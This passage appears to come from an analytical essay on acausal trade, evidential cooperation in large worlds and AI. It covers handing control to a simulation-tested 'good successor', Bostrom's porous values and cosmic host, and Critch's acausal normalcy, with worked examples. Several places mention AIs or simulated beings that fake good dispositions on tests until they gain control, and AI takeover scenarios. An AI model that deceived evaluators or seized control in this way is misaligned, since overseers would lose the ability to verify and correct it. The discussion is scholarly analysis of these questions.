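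or when *p* is above about 47%. Matolcsi's AI needed a credence of only 9% because the simulators offered it ten planets for one. Here the exchange is one world for one, so it appeals mainly to a civilization that rates its own chances poorly. At a 0.1 chance of success, a credence of just over 9% would be enough here too.

### Testing for a civilization that tests others

Willingness to give up control isn't enough to pass the test. One commenter pointed out that a civilization that would hand its world to anyone is a bad choice, because giving it control is like giving control to a random civilization. The simulators want a civilization that would check whether its own successor was generous in the right way, and that successor would have to do the same. Each has to make inferences about the others by simulating small versions of them.

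Christiano thought this needed no complicated machinery. Under his proposed scheme, X, you let the simulated people out with whatever probability you think a civilization of them would run X. The commenter replied that X appears in its own definition, so someone would have to work out what it means before applying it exactly. Christiano accepted that he couldn't define X formally, but thought people watching a simulated civilization build an AI could see whether the civilization was doing X, and could judge any cleverer scheme it came up with when they saw it.

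This may be right for simple cases, but "generous" covers several dispositions. Suppose the simulated beings concluded that they should pursue only their own values and cooperate only with agents strong enough to be useful to them. They might deal honourably with other powerful civilizations, and so pass a test of cooperation alone, but still have no interest in rewarding a civilization that had given its power away.

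Another problem is that simulators who rely on perfect simulation can hand control only to civilizations smaller than their own. A simulated civilization uses less computing power than its hosts, and any civilization it simulates uses less again. If each could spare a tenth of its computing power, the third would have a hundredth as much as the first. To choose a successor of their own size, the simulators would have to predict what it would do without running all of it. The commenter thought this might be about as hard as alignment, since humans know little about how alien societies behave, and anyone who could predict them might be able to use that skill to align AIs made from evolutionary simulations.

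Christiano answered that the simulators could leave out most of the parts that take a lot of computing power. They could run many individuals and groups through the important decisions, and for humans he thought this might never require a population above 100,000. When the simulated people ran an experiment that would take a lot of computing power to simulate, the simulators could show them a made-up result, because simulating a person who thinks she has seen a huge computation takes little more computing power than simulating her brain. The simulators could try every plausible result to see how the response changed. They could also recruit some of the aliens to explain how their society would decide.

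These shortcuts would save a great deal of computing, but they make deception harder to rule out. Beings who suspected a test could behave generously until they were in charge, and Christiano says his argument depends on how well the simulators can judge intentions. Soares's doubts about verifying a misaligned AI's promises also apply here. If alignment is hard because minds are hard to predict, a handover requires less dependence, but the test is also less reliable.

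### Where control ends up

The same commenter suggested treating the arrangement as a Markov chain, a system that moves from one state to another with fixed probabilities. Each civilization is a point in a network, and each link has a probability that one civilization passes control to the other. A civilization can also leave the network by going extinct, aligning its own AI or preventing unaligned AI in some other way. Humans then have to choose where to pass control so that the chain is likely to end in a good outcome, preferably one close to what their own aligned AI would have produced.

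Suppose that whenever a member of a group holds control, it has a 30% chance of aligning its AI, a 60% chance of passing control to another member, and a 10% chance of destroying itself. Control eventually ends with an aligned AI in 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, of cases. If half of the handovers went to outsiders who always failed, the figure would fall to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3), or about 43%. If every member always passed control on, nobody would ever align an AI, so some members have to be safe enough to keep control and use it.

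The commenter's tentative strategy was to find a set of civilizations that have some chance of solving alignment, mostly pass control to one another when they don't, and are easy to recognise without detailed simulation. The commenter doubted that this was the best possible strategy. It would also leave open whose values won, since in the example the 75% includes successes by any member of the group. Humans who cared only about their own values would need a fair share of those successes to be theirs. (Bargains among many kinds of distant agents needn't involve giving up control at all, and raise problems of their own.)

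### Counting kindness twice

Christiano finds the golden rule very compelling, and thinks that a good "cosmic citizen" might hand control to aliens for the same reason that people in one country shouldn't ruin those in another. Dai asked whether he meant the rule as a value, caring about aliens for their own sake, or as a policy that his decision theory recommended. Someone who treated it as both might count the same intuition twice and be too generous.

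The numbers show how this could change a decision. Suppose each civilization now gives a world run by the other's values a worth of *v*, where a world run by its own is worth 1. The required dependence becomes

(a − v)/(1 − a × v).

With *a* at 0.9 and *v* at 0.5, the threshold is 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73, so a civilization that estimated the dependence at 0.8 would hand over control. But if it had put *v* at 0.5 only because helping strangers felt right, and that feeling came entirely from the advantages of mutual cooperation, then its real *v* is 0. The threshold goes back to 0.9, and the civilization should keep control.

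Christiano replied that his intuition came before any clear separation between values and decision theory. If decision theory turned out to explain the intuition, he would treat it as weaker evidence about his values, and if his values explained it, he would treat it as weaker evidence about decision theory, though he might endorse some kinds of double counting. He leaned slightly towards caring more about indirectly good successors, but doubted that there was a sharp line between them and directly good ones. An agent that sets aside enough of what it knows about itself may not know which civilization's values it has, in which case it is unclear whether it is bargaining with the other civilizations or caring about them.

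This is a reasonable description of an unsettled mind, but a developer can't use it to choose a value of *v*. To do that, she would have to ask how much she would still care about the aliens if she were certain that no one anywhere would return the favour.

### A second-best plan

Christiano doesn't recommend handing control to an unaligned AI, even one that is probably a good successor, if people can build an aligned one. An aligned AI would let them think for longer and still hand over control later, whereas a handover is irreversible. He suggests this only as a fallback if alignment proves very difficult. In 2018 he guessed that good successors could recover about a quarter of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, but said that further thought might lower this to zero or raise it above 90%.

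His estimate concerns the other stars and galaxies, not the people on Earth. If another civilization did the same for us, it would release simulated humans into its own world. That would not help a developer who wanted to protect people now alive, and she would need some other reason to expect her successor to spare them.

Others have since proposed less drastic versions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, but only after those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* suggests trying to give AIs good values even if they may escape human control, and mentions acausal reasons to make them good citizens among distant agents. Its practical argument is that some morally useful traits might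 be about as easy to train as obedience.

Forethought adapts Christiano's test to AI systems. Humans would put an AI in a simulation where it had to decide whether to give power to an alien intelligence it had designed. If the AI chose a successor that had itself behaved cooperatively, humans might have reason to empower the AI. Forethought calls the idea incredibly complicated. It also discusses a simpler fallback of training several models under different conditions, testing them for good dispositions and deploying the best, but warns that models may work out what the tests are for and fake the results. An AI that faked its way through Christiano's test would be given control of the world without being willing to give that control to anyone else.

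## Cooperating with distant civilizations by evidence alone

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) means promoting the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that similar agents promote yours. Unlike Christiano's plan, which depends on testing whoever receives control, ECL involves no test and no handover. Oesterheld (2017) set out the idea, then called multiverse-wide superrationality, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*.

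He starts from one of Hofstadter's games. Twenty people who think alike about odd problems receive the same letter. Each can answer C, which gives every other player $2, or D, which gives herself $5. They can't communicate, and each cares only about her own money. Whatever the others do, D pays a player $5 more than C does. But each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D. A player who thinks her answering C raises the probability that each of the others does so by *r* can expect 19 × 2 × *r* dollars from it. She should answer C if *r* is above 5/38, or about 0.13.

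On Earth this reasoning seldom matters, because people usually have better evidence about what others will do. Oesterheld thinks it matters a great deal if the universe contains huge numbers of agents who reason as we do but want different things. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with very little of it left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or build a society full of happiness, art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents who want such things. Far away, someone who cares mainly about art lives in a world that already has plenty of it, but also has a lot of misery she could easily relieve. Both do better if each serves the other's values, and although they can't communicate, each one's choice is evidence about what the other will choose.

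### Help without a partner

In the usual kind of acausal trade, each party must predict what the other would do in return. Matolcsi's paperclipper spares the Earth because it expects particular humans to reward it. An agent practising ECL doesn't need to find anyone who would return her help. Suppose Ann can help only Ben, Ben can help only Cara, and Cara can help only Ann. If all three reason alike, Ann's decision to help Ben is evidence that Cara will help her. Oesterheld concludes that agents should help even those who could never help them, provided that the beneficiaries also cooperate on these grounds.

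An agent's case for cooperating depends on how many others become more likely to cooperate given that she does, even if many would defect anyway. If her cooperating raises each of a billion agents' chance of cooperating by one percentage point, she can expect 10 million more cooperators. Oesterheld denies that this is a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. He compares it to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue, which almost certainly holds many blue balls. His answer works if the links between agents are mostly independent. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that she is linked to all of them and a 99% chance that she is linked to none, she is betting on a small chance of a very large benefit.

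The line between ECL and other acausal trade may also be less sharp than it looks. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, points out that an agent must still estimate what a similar but not identical agent would do, given her own choice, while that agent is trying to estimate the same thing about her. One reader of the draft commented that this problem was connected to his own doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

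### When cooperating pays

An agent's choice is also evidence about agents who share her values. If she compromises, they probably compromise too, and her values lose what those agents would otherwise have done for them. Let N_s be the number of decisions by agents who share her values that her choice is evidence about. To find it, multiply the number of such agents by the average dependence of their choices on hers, and add 1 for her own decision. Let N_o be the corresponding number for agents with other values. If cooperating costs her values *c* per decision of the first kind and gains them *g* per decision of the second, she should cooperate when

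g × N_o > c × N_s.

In one of Treutlein's examples, each agent can produce 3 units for her own values and nothing for the other kind's, or cooperate and produce 2 units for each. Cooperating therefore gives up *c* = 1 unit for her own values and adds *g* = 2 for the other kind's. Each agent thinks any other agent is equally likely to share her values or not, and expects everyone to choose as she does. With one other agent, the expected number of agents who share her values, counting herself, is N_s = 1.5, and the expected number who don't is N_o = 0.5. If everyone cooperated, she would gain 2 × 0.5 = 1 and lose 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, so she should keep to her own values. With ten others, N_s is 6 and N_o is 5. She would gain 10 and lose 6, so she should cooperate, because the unit she gives up herself is a smaller part of the total when there are more agents.

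In a very large population, the overall strength of the dependence hardly matters either. With the same *g* and *c*, and a million agents of each kind, the results are roughly:

| Dependence: same values | Dependence: other values | Loss (c × N_s) | Gain (g × N_o) | Cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 20,000 | Yes |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 100 | 200 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 10,000 | 8,000 | No |

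Making every link a hundred times weaker doesn't change whether she should cooperate, but weakening only the links to agents with other values can. With these numbers, she should cooperate only if N_o is more than half of N_s.

The gain *g* includes only benefits to her own values, and a cooperating agent may divide its help among many. Oesterheld considers *n* perfectly linked agents who all want different things. Each can produce a benefit of b_u for itself or a benefit of b_other for each of *k* agents chosen at random. If they all help, each agent expects a benefit of n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other, and should prefer this if it exceeds b_u. The population size *n* cancels out because adding agents adds helpers but makes each helper less likely to choose any given agent.

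### Choosing the same compromise

The cooperative choice is obvious when everyone faces the same two options, but agents in different worlds have different resources and abilities. Oesterheld illustrates this with three people who own different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake and like the two flavours to different degrees. They can post cake to one another but can't communicate. Many exchanges would make all three better off, but if one sends a slice of strawberry, it isn't clear how much vanilla she should expect to receive.

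Oesterheld suggests that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utilities. Treutlein proves that agents who use different weights will generally miss opportunities to benefit everyone. Say that one agent can turn a unit of benefit for Alice into 2 for Bob, while another can turn a unit for Alice into 4 for Bob. If the second agent takes 1 from Alice, Bob gains 4. If the first then takes 3 from Bob, Alice gains 1.5. Alice ends up 0.5 ahead and Bob 1 ahead. (The proof assumes smooth trade-offs, and that the value of what one agent does doesn't depend on what the others do.)

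Choosing the weights is harder. Oesterheld suggests, among other options, scaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance. Treutlein gives an example in which this would leave one player worse off than if she hadn't taken part. She can give up 1 unit to provide a second player with 3, but the second player has nothing useful to offer in return. Their utilities already have the same variance, and the total is highest if the first player makes the sacrifice, so she has no reason to join the compromise.

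Treutlein therefore models ECL as a bargaining problem, even though nobody bargains. The model includes every outcome the agents could produce together and a disagreement point, which is what they get if they don't compromise. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point.

In his example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice gets 1 unit of utility from every unit of resources that either of them spends on her values. Bob has diminishing returns in each of their worlds: spending *x* on his values in one world gives him √(2x) units of utility. If they ignore each other, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. In the Nash solution, Alice spends about 1.85 on Bob's values and Bob spends about 3.15 on hers, which raises her utility to 11.3 and his to 3.85.

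A few plausible requirements single out this solution. It must leave no mutual gains unused, treat the players symmetrically and not depend on the units in which anyone's utility is expressed. If some players keep their shares and the others renegotiate, the others should also get the same shares as before. Treutlein hopes that distant agents looking for a simple, well-supported rule will find the same one. He describes this as a judgement of psychological plausibility, and the model doesn't prove it.

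### Uncertainty about the other agents

An agent doesn't know who else exists. Treutlein therefore gives each agent a type, consisting of its values and circumstances, and beliefs about the types of the others. If there are *n* agents, one of type *t* expects a utility of

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t).

Here *u*(*t*′, *t*) is the utility an agent of type *t*′ produces for type *t*'s values, and *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability an agent of type *t* assigns to any other agent being of type *t*′. The sum runs over every type, including the agent's own. When *n* is large, almost all of the agent's expected utility comes from other agents.

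A compromise benefits her if her expected gains from other types exceed her expected losses from her own type. This is the earlier condition with probabilities in place of numbers of decisions. If *g* is 2 and *c* is 1, she benefits if she expects more than a third of other agents to have different values. Treutlein argues that the same probabilities can include doubts about whether the others reason similarly enough.

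The gains can shrink quickly as these probabilities fall. Suppose that there are two types with equal resources, that each thinks any other agent has a probability *p* of being the other type, and that utility in each world is the square root of what agents spend there. The best symmetrical compromise is then:

| Probability of the other type, *p* | Share of resources spent on the other type's values | Gain over no compromise |
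|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

A lower *p* reduces the gain because each type gives less to the other and expects fewer agents of the other type to give. Treutlein finds that the gain falls more slowly if utility depends on the logarithm of resources.

Treutlein also asks whether such a compromise could be an equilibrium. If each agent treats the others' behaviour as fixed, the only equilibrium has everyone pursuing their own values. So he uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's notion of a dependency equilibrium, in which the agents share beliefs about how their actions are correlated, and every action an agent might take is best for that agent when each option is judged by what it implies about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation between twins in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium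 if it leaves everyone at least as well off as the ordinary equilibrium, so the Nash bargaining solution is one.

This proves that cooperation can be rational for agents with the right beliefs, but not that agents will have those beliefs. Countless other compromises are dependency equilibria too, and so is everyone ignoring everyone else.

The results depend on some strong assumptions. Much of the analysis requires values that add up across worlds, which includes a total utilitarian's values but excludes those of someone who cares about average happiness in the universe. The results also assume a finite number of agents, though the universe is most likely to be large enough for ECL if it is infinite. Finally, they assume that agents can commit themselves to the compromise and won't later learn anything that would make them want to change it.

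Some agents might also do better by forming a smaller group, and Treutlein shows that this can make the Nash solution unstable. A stable compromise always exists if values add up across worlds and a breakaway group expects the outsiders to choose whatever efficient strategy is worst for it, but may not exist if the outsiders would go back to pursuing their own values. Two agents who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

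### What would change for AI

Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of ECL*, considers what people should do differently if the argument is right. His advice is for people with what he calls universe-wide values, who would care mostly about distant worlds if they thought they could influence enough of them. He thinks ECL gives them a reason to care more about the universe-wide values of other humans, aliens and perhaps misaligned AIs. They should discount each group's values to the extent that their own choices are less closely linked to that group's choices than to the choices of agents who share their values.

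The case is strongest for other humans. Some people who think about the far future mainly want to create a lot of good, while others mainly want to prevent suffering, and members of both groups have already thought about ECL in similar ways. Finnveden feels that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his, so he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. Factions competing to shape the future should also put less effort into defeating each other and more into preventing disasters they both want to avoid. But he doubts that this is very relevant to competition between AI companies or between the United States and China, which he doesn't see as contests between universe-wide values.

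Finnveden estimates that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to influence how an AI from Earth would treat other civilizations, because it gives people more reason to care about aliens. The estimate relies partly on his intuition that people would care a little about alien values anyway. Human extinction from causes other than AI also becomes slightly less bad, because aliens would eventually use some of the space that humans left empty. He estimates that about a third of the space humans could reach first would never be reached by aliens. If there is a one in three chance that intelligence doesn't evolve again on Earth, roughly a tenth of the space would stay empty on average. Preventing extinction would then keep at least a tenth of its previous value. The value would fall that far only for someone who cared as much about alien values as about her own, and Finnveden would be surprised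 if ECL justified caring more than half as much.

If human choices are also evidence about the choices of distant misaligned AIs, people have some reason to care about those AIs' goals. An AI takeover on Earth would be slightly less bad if it served goals that many distant AIs shared. Finnveden thinks this probably doesn't reduce the usefulness of alignment work by more than half. The evidential link between human and AI choices may be weak or absent, and an AI that took over might not care about what happens elsewhere in the universe or practise ECL. Preventing extinction from other causes, which he treats as the main alternative to alignment work, also becomes less valuable.

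In the deployment example, if ECL led the developer to value a misaligned AI's future at 5 instead of 0, her threshold would fall from 75% to about 74% (70/95). At a value of 50, it would fall to 50%. But as with Matolcsi's rescue, the threshold doesn't move if waiting only postpones the same risk. ECL therefore gives her little reason to hurry.

### Shaping an AI that might be misaligned

Developers could also try to influence what an AI would be like if they failed to align it, for example by making it more inclined to seek mutually beneficial agreements or to pursue goals that distant misaligned AIs would approve of. An AI that practised ECL might leave humans a solar system, but only if some distant agents particularly valued the survival of civilizations like ours.

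Finnveden finds it very difficult to tell which such changes would do more good than harm. A single change can benefit several parties, which complicates the question. An AI that trades with distant civilizations helps them, which may be good by human standards, but it also advances its own goals. Whether people should welcome the AI's gains may depend on whether human choices are evidence about what distant AIs choose.

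The earlier condition shows how this could reverse the answer. Suppose that a change sets human values back by 1 unit for each decision by agents who share them, and that each linked decision by a misaligned AI benefits human values by 2 units. The change then gains 1.2 units for every unit it loses if N_o is 0.6 times N_s, but only 0.8 if N_o is 0.4 times N_s, in which case the developers have made the future worse by their own standards. Nobody knows the ratio of N_o to N_s well enough to say which case applies.

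Finnveden is unsure whether human choices are linked to AIs' choices at all. AI minds probably differ more from human minds than evolved aliens' minds do, and AIs face different decisions. A developer choosing how to train a model and a superintelligence choosing how to use a galaxy may have little in common beyond an abstract argument about cooperation. An EDT agent also can't influence what it has already learned, so a superintelligence that had worked out how civilizations like ours behave couldn't treat its own choice as evidence about them.

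### Links to agents who want the same things

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He sees this as a reason to doubt that ECL should guide humans and early AIs, and probably advanced superintelligences too.

Finnveden considers a similar objection. A person's decision may mostly be evidence about people who are especially like her and react to the argument for ECL in the same way, and shared values may be part of what makes them alike. For example, someone who wants to reduce suffering might accept a compromise because she thinks it would reduce suffering. A distant artist would have to ask whether the compromise would produce more art, and could easily reach a different conclusion.

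On the other side, Finnveden notes that the argument for ECL is much the same whatever an agent wants, so accepting it could be about equally good evidence about agents with any values. Oesterheld adds that agents with almost any values can follow EDT, and is sceptical that people are linked only to near-copies of themselves.

DiGiovanni's objection matters more for some bargains than for others. Suppose that an agent's values are rare, that cooperators divide their help evenly among all the agents, and that each act of cooperation produces a total benefit of *T*. Let *r* now be her dependence with agents who have other values, as a fraction of her dependence with those who share hers. The number of different values cancels out again, and she should cooperate if

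r × T > c.

If the benefit of cooperating is twice the sacrifice, *r* must exceed 0.5. If it is ten times the sacrifice, *r* must exceed 0.1, the lowest figure Finnveden suggests for humans with different values. In Oesterheld's example, a sacrifice of 1 produces a benefit of 100, so an *r* above 0.01 is enough. Agents may therefore have reason to make very efficient sacrifices for those with different values, even if they are far more closely linked to those who share their values. But people who know almost nothing about what distant agents want will find it hard to identify sacrifices that efficient.

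Oesterheld thinks it is implausible in general that the links are negative, meaning that one agent's cooperation is evidence against others cooperating. Learning that one randomly chosen agent cooperates should make a person expect more cooperation from the rest. The average link also can't be very negative in a large population. If each agent either cooperates (1) or defects (0), the average covariance between pairs of *n* agents can be as high as 1/4 but can't be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is almost zero when *n* is large. This doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection, which requires only that the links between agents with different values are much weaker.

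### Whose probabilities?

Another objection is that there may be no objective fact about how strong the links are. EDT relies on the agent's own probabilities, and there is no record of distant civilizations to check them against.

Two civilizations with the same evidence but different starting assumptions might estimate *r* at 0.6 and 0.1. If each can give up 1 unit to produce 2 for others, the first cooperates and the second doesn't. Neither has miscalculated, and neither will ever observe anything that shows its estimate was wrong. If most civilizations resemble the second, the first gives up resources and gets much less in return than it expected.

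Treutlein's model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone has the same beliefs about how their choices are correlated. He calls this assumption too restrictive unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation makes those beliefs agree, and ECL requires neither. He also doubts that an agent can settle on her probabilities before choosing. How she commits to respond to others may affect what they do, so she is already making choices while she works out the probabilities.

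Defenders of ECL reply that good reasoners probably converge. If there is one correct way to reason, capable agents should tend to find it, and if there isn't, successful agents should still tend to use methods that work. This is plausible for arithmetic and engineering, where agents can see the consequences of their mistakes. It is less convincing for ECL, whose benefits come from places the agent can never observe. A civilization that spends resources on the values of distant civilizations doesn't become more successful at home, and if anything has slightly less to spend there than a rival that keeps everything.

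They also reply that agents can face the same decision even if their options are very different. Each can decide whether to commit to promoting the combined values of everyone who cooperates on these grounds, and work out the details later. A human's commitment could then be evidence about an alien's, even if the two then acted in entirely different ways. This would solve much of the problem of unequal options, but only if agents saw the decision this way. A civilization that saw itself as choosing how best to pursue its own values would take its choice as evidence mainly about others doing the same.

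Defenders accept that the ratio of the links is a large source of uncertainty, and that ECL isn't worth acting on if the ratio is too low. At least one believes it is high enough, but offers this only as a personal view. Some would also act on ECL despite doubting EDT, because so much is at stake if EDT is right. Defenders recommend doing things that many different agents would probably welcome, above all building AIs that cooperate with others whether or not those AIs are aligned. Little work is currently going into settling the ratio. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that hosts Oesterheld's paper, doesn't currently treat ECL as a research priority, according to its *Overview* of work on the subject.

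## Building AI to respect the norms of other civilizations

People who practise ECL have to guess what distant civilizations want. They could leave this to a superintelligence, which would be far better at it, if they gave the AI a reason to care about the answer. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) suggests this as a fallback for builders who can't specify good values in time. They would build their AI to do what the superintelligences of other civilizations would want, and hope that some of those care about humans.

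### Goals that outsiders can satisfy cheaply

In an earlier version of the idea, the AI would copy whatever it believed alien superintelligences would build. The builders would have to define what counts as a good copy. People would say that a large person is more like a small person than like a cylinder of the large person's size and mass, but a crude physical measure could give the opposite result. In another version, the AI would follow the instructions that aliens would give it if asked. The builders would have to program it to identify superintelligent agents in its own model of the world and work out what instructions they would give.

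Bostrom's newer version uses acausal trade. The builders make the AI want a "cookie", a small object such as a particular one-megabyte file, to exist in many distant regions. The AI can easily make one in its own region but can't reach the others. Alien superintelligences can make the rest using very few resources. Each alien makes a cookie because it predicts that the AI will use some of the AI's resources as the alien would like, and the AI does so because it predicts that the aliens will make the cookies. Bostrom calls such a goal porous because it occupies a large volume but leaves most of the space free for other things.

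An alien that cared about humans could use its influence to have the AI look after the people on Earth. This is better than helping them directly, because the AI, unlike the alien, can identify them.

The cookie has to take very few resources to make because only the AI has any use for it. Suppose the AI will give influence worth 10 to an alien in return for a cookie. If making the cookie uses resources worth 9 to the alien, only 1 is left for things that humans or aliens care about. If it uses resources worth a millionth, almost the whole 10 is left.

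The builders would combine this goal with the best values they could otherwise write down. Let U₁ measure how well the AI satisfies those values, and let U₂ be the fraction of alien superintelligences that make a cookie. When U₁ is positive, the AI maximises

U = U₁ × (1 + γ × U₂),

plus a tiny term that makes it want cookies even if U₁ is zero. The weight γ determines how much the cookies matter.

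Suppose the builders make a mistake and U₁ turns out to count paperclips. The AI controls 100 billion galaxies, and γ is 0.1. If it can persuade 1% of the aliens to make a cookie, its utility rises by a factor of 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.001, so it would give up about 0.1% of its galaxies, or 100 million, to bring this about. Say that the aliens capture only 1% of this, that only 1% of them care about humans at all, and that those give human-friendly values only 1% of the weight in their decisions. Humans would still get 100 galaxies. (Bostrom puts the figures at a billion galaxies and a thousand, which is ten times what his formula gives.)

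The formula changes the AI's goal but not how it makes decisions, so a CDT AI would still ignore acausal offers and do nothing to get cookies. The plan also assumes that the builders can install this goal correctly after failing to install human values. Developers train today's systems instead of writing their goals as formulas, so they would have to use the same methods that had just failed.

### Designing the cookie

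Other superintelligences must be able to guess what the cookie is, but human-level civilizations shouldn't be able to, because they might make it by accident and have little to offer in return. A superintelligence doesn't have to guess correctly the first time. If each attempt took no more resources than a floppy disk, it could easily make a septillion attempts.

Deciding how to count cookies is harder. The builders could define U₂ as the fraction of all regions the size of our observable universe that contain a cookie. But if only one region in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence, all the aliens together could hardly change U₂, and the AI would ignore them. If the builders instead define U₂ as the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie, an alien can gain influence by creating copies of itself, and rivals might waste as much competing this way as the influence was worth. Bostrom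 would therefore count only superintelligences that arose independently. Even then, each would gain by preventing others from arising.

Very large numbers of aliens or AIs also cause problems. If too many aliens make cookies, each one's share of influence falls until it barely makes up for the resources used to make the cookie, so Bostrom would have the AI care only about a limited number of its nearest neighbours. If too many AIs want cookies, aliens will make every kind anyway, and each AI can enjoy them without giving any influence in return, so he would have the AI count only cookies that aliens make specifically to trade with it.

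Builders probably couldn't select partners who resemble humans by defining the cookie as a file of the human genome. In a small universe, probably nobody else would have that genome. In a universe large enough for some other species to have it, there would also be AIs that wanted almost every other possible genome. Any superintelligence could then make a genome at random and expect to find a buyer, so nobody could tell from the file who had made it.

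### The cosmic host

Bostrom proposed porous values for builders who had nothing better, but he also thought that giving other civilizations some influence might be a nice thing to do for its own sake. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft in outline form, applies a similar thought to any superintelligence, including one that its builders know how to align. The argument runs roughly as follows:

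1. There probably is a cosmic host, made up of the civilizations, simulators, superintelligences or gods whose preferences dominate on the largest scale.
2. The host may care about what happens in places it doesn't directly control.
3. It can influence those places by making what it does elsewhere depend on its models of how their inhabitants act.
4. Its members may share norms.
5. If they do, we have prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.
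6. We therefore have reason to build superintelligence that respects them.

The host could consist of distant civilizations in a very large universe, or of whoever is running our simulation, if we are in one. Some religions describe a being that would qualify as a member of the host, and humans might one day build a member themselves.

The many-worlds interpretation could make it more likely that we are in a simulation. Suppose a fair quantum coin determines whether somebody runs 999 simulations of our world. If only one result happens, there is about a 50% chance that we are in a simulation, assuming that our existence isn't evidence for the result with more people. If both results happen in different branches, simulated people have about 99.8% of the weight. But Bostrom notes that the expected number of simulated people is the same either way, so this may not matter to someone who cares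 impartially about everyone.

Only part of the argument needs an acausal theory:

| Step | If we are in a simulation or later meet the host | If we never have contact |
|---|---|---|
| The host exists and may care about us | No acausal theory needed | No acausal theory needed |
| It influences what we do | Causal | Acausal |
| Its members agree on norms | Causal if they can communicate | Acausal if they can't |
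| We have prudential reasons to comply | Causal | Acausal |
| We have moral reasons to comply | No acausal theory needed | No acausal theory needed |

Suppose an AI gives up 2 points of value by respecting the norms, and the host's goodwill is worth 50 points if we ever come within its reach. A CDT builder should make the AI respect the norms if she thinks contact is more than 4% likely. At 3%, the expected benefit is only 1.5 points. A builder who accepts an acausal theory can also count what unreachable members of the host might do for her values elsewhere. If that is worth 20 points, and they are five percentage points more likely to do it if her AI respects the norms, her expected benefit rises by 1 point to 2.5, which is more than the 2 points given up.

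Bostrom might object to this calculation, since he warns that a "hard maximizing mindset" may be the wrong way to approach the host, and recommends humility. He also gives moral reasons for respecting the host's norms, which apply whatever the host will do for us. Cosmic norms might be part of what morality consists of. The host might also understand morality better than we do, as it does nearly everything else. Or we might owe it ordinary consideration, just as a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if the others want it open, even if she is strong enough to shut it.

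### Whether and when to build

The host may also want us to build superintelligence. Humans know little about cosmic norms, have little motivation to follow them, and can affect almost nothing beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms and act on them across a much larger region. If it were fully aligned with the host, it would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. The host would have less reason to want a quarrelsome superintelligence, so its preference depends on what kind humans are likely to build.

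Bostrom tentatively concludes that the host would mind a delay mainly if it made humans much less likely ever to build superintelligence, since a century is negligible on an astronomical scale. He thinks a six-month global moratorium is more likely to become permanent than a six-month pause by a developer with a year's lead. The developer would stop to check its safety measures, and its pause would end when competitors caught up, if not before. A moratorium that opponents of AI persuaded world leaders to impose may harden opinion and create agencies with an interest in extending it.

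This argument still allows some delays. Suppose the host values a cooperative superintelligence at 100, and values both an uncooperative one and none at all at 0. Building now gives a 70% chance of a cooperative one, and a pause would raise this to 80%. The host should then favour the pause if the chance of it becoming permanent is below 12.5%. If an uncooperative superintelligence is instead worth −50, this limit rises to about 21%.

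It isn't clear that the host would want humans to solve alignment. The host has a reason to favour AIs with human values, because misaligned AIs may want unlimited resources, whereas most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of a hundred. But if alignment tends to fail in the same way everywhere, and the host consists mostly of the resulting AIs, they may prefer that we fail too.

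*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) sets aside simulations, non-causal decision theories and trade between superintelligences as "arcane" considerations that are relevant and important but harder to understand. It considers what would be best for people now alive. In its simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching immediately raises their life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below about 97%. In more detailed models, the best choice is often to move quickly to the point where developers could deploy superintelligence and then pause briefly. These results don't depend on the cosmic host, and the paper doesn't claim to show which timeline is best overall.

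### Ordinary manners on a large scale

The AI researcher Andrew Critch expects these norms to be fairly familiar. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he argues that each civilization can reason about what civilizations in general would accept, much as moral philosophers already do, without needing to simulate the others or make separate bargains.

This sounds circular, because each civilization's conclusion depends on everyone else's. Critch points to a result in logic, Payor's lemma, which shows how the circle can close. Let *x* mean "everyone keeps the norm", and write □*x* for "*x* is provable". Suppose that everyone keeps the norm if they can prove that *x* is true if provable. Then *x* follows in six lines:

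1. x → (□x → x), since a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), since whatever provably follows from a provable statement is also provable.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), since line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The same proof works for any norm. Civilizations could use it to agree to leave each other's planets alone or to cover every planet with paperclips. The proof applies only to civilizations that have adopted the rule in line 3 and know that the others have too.

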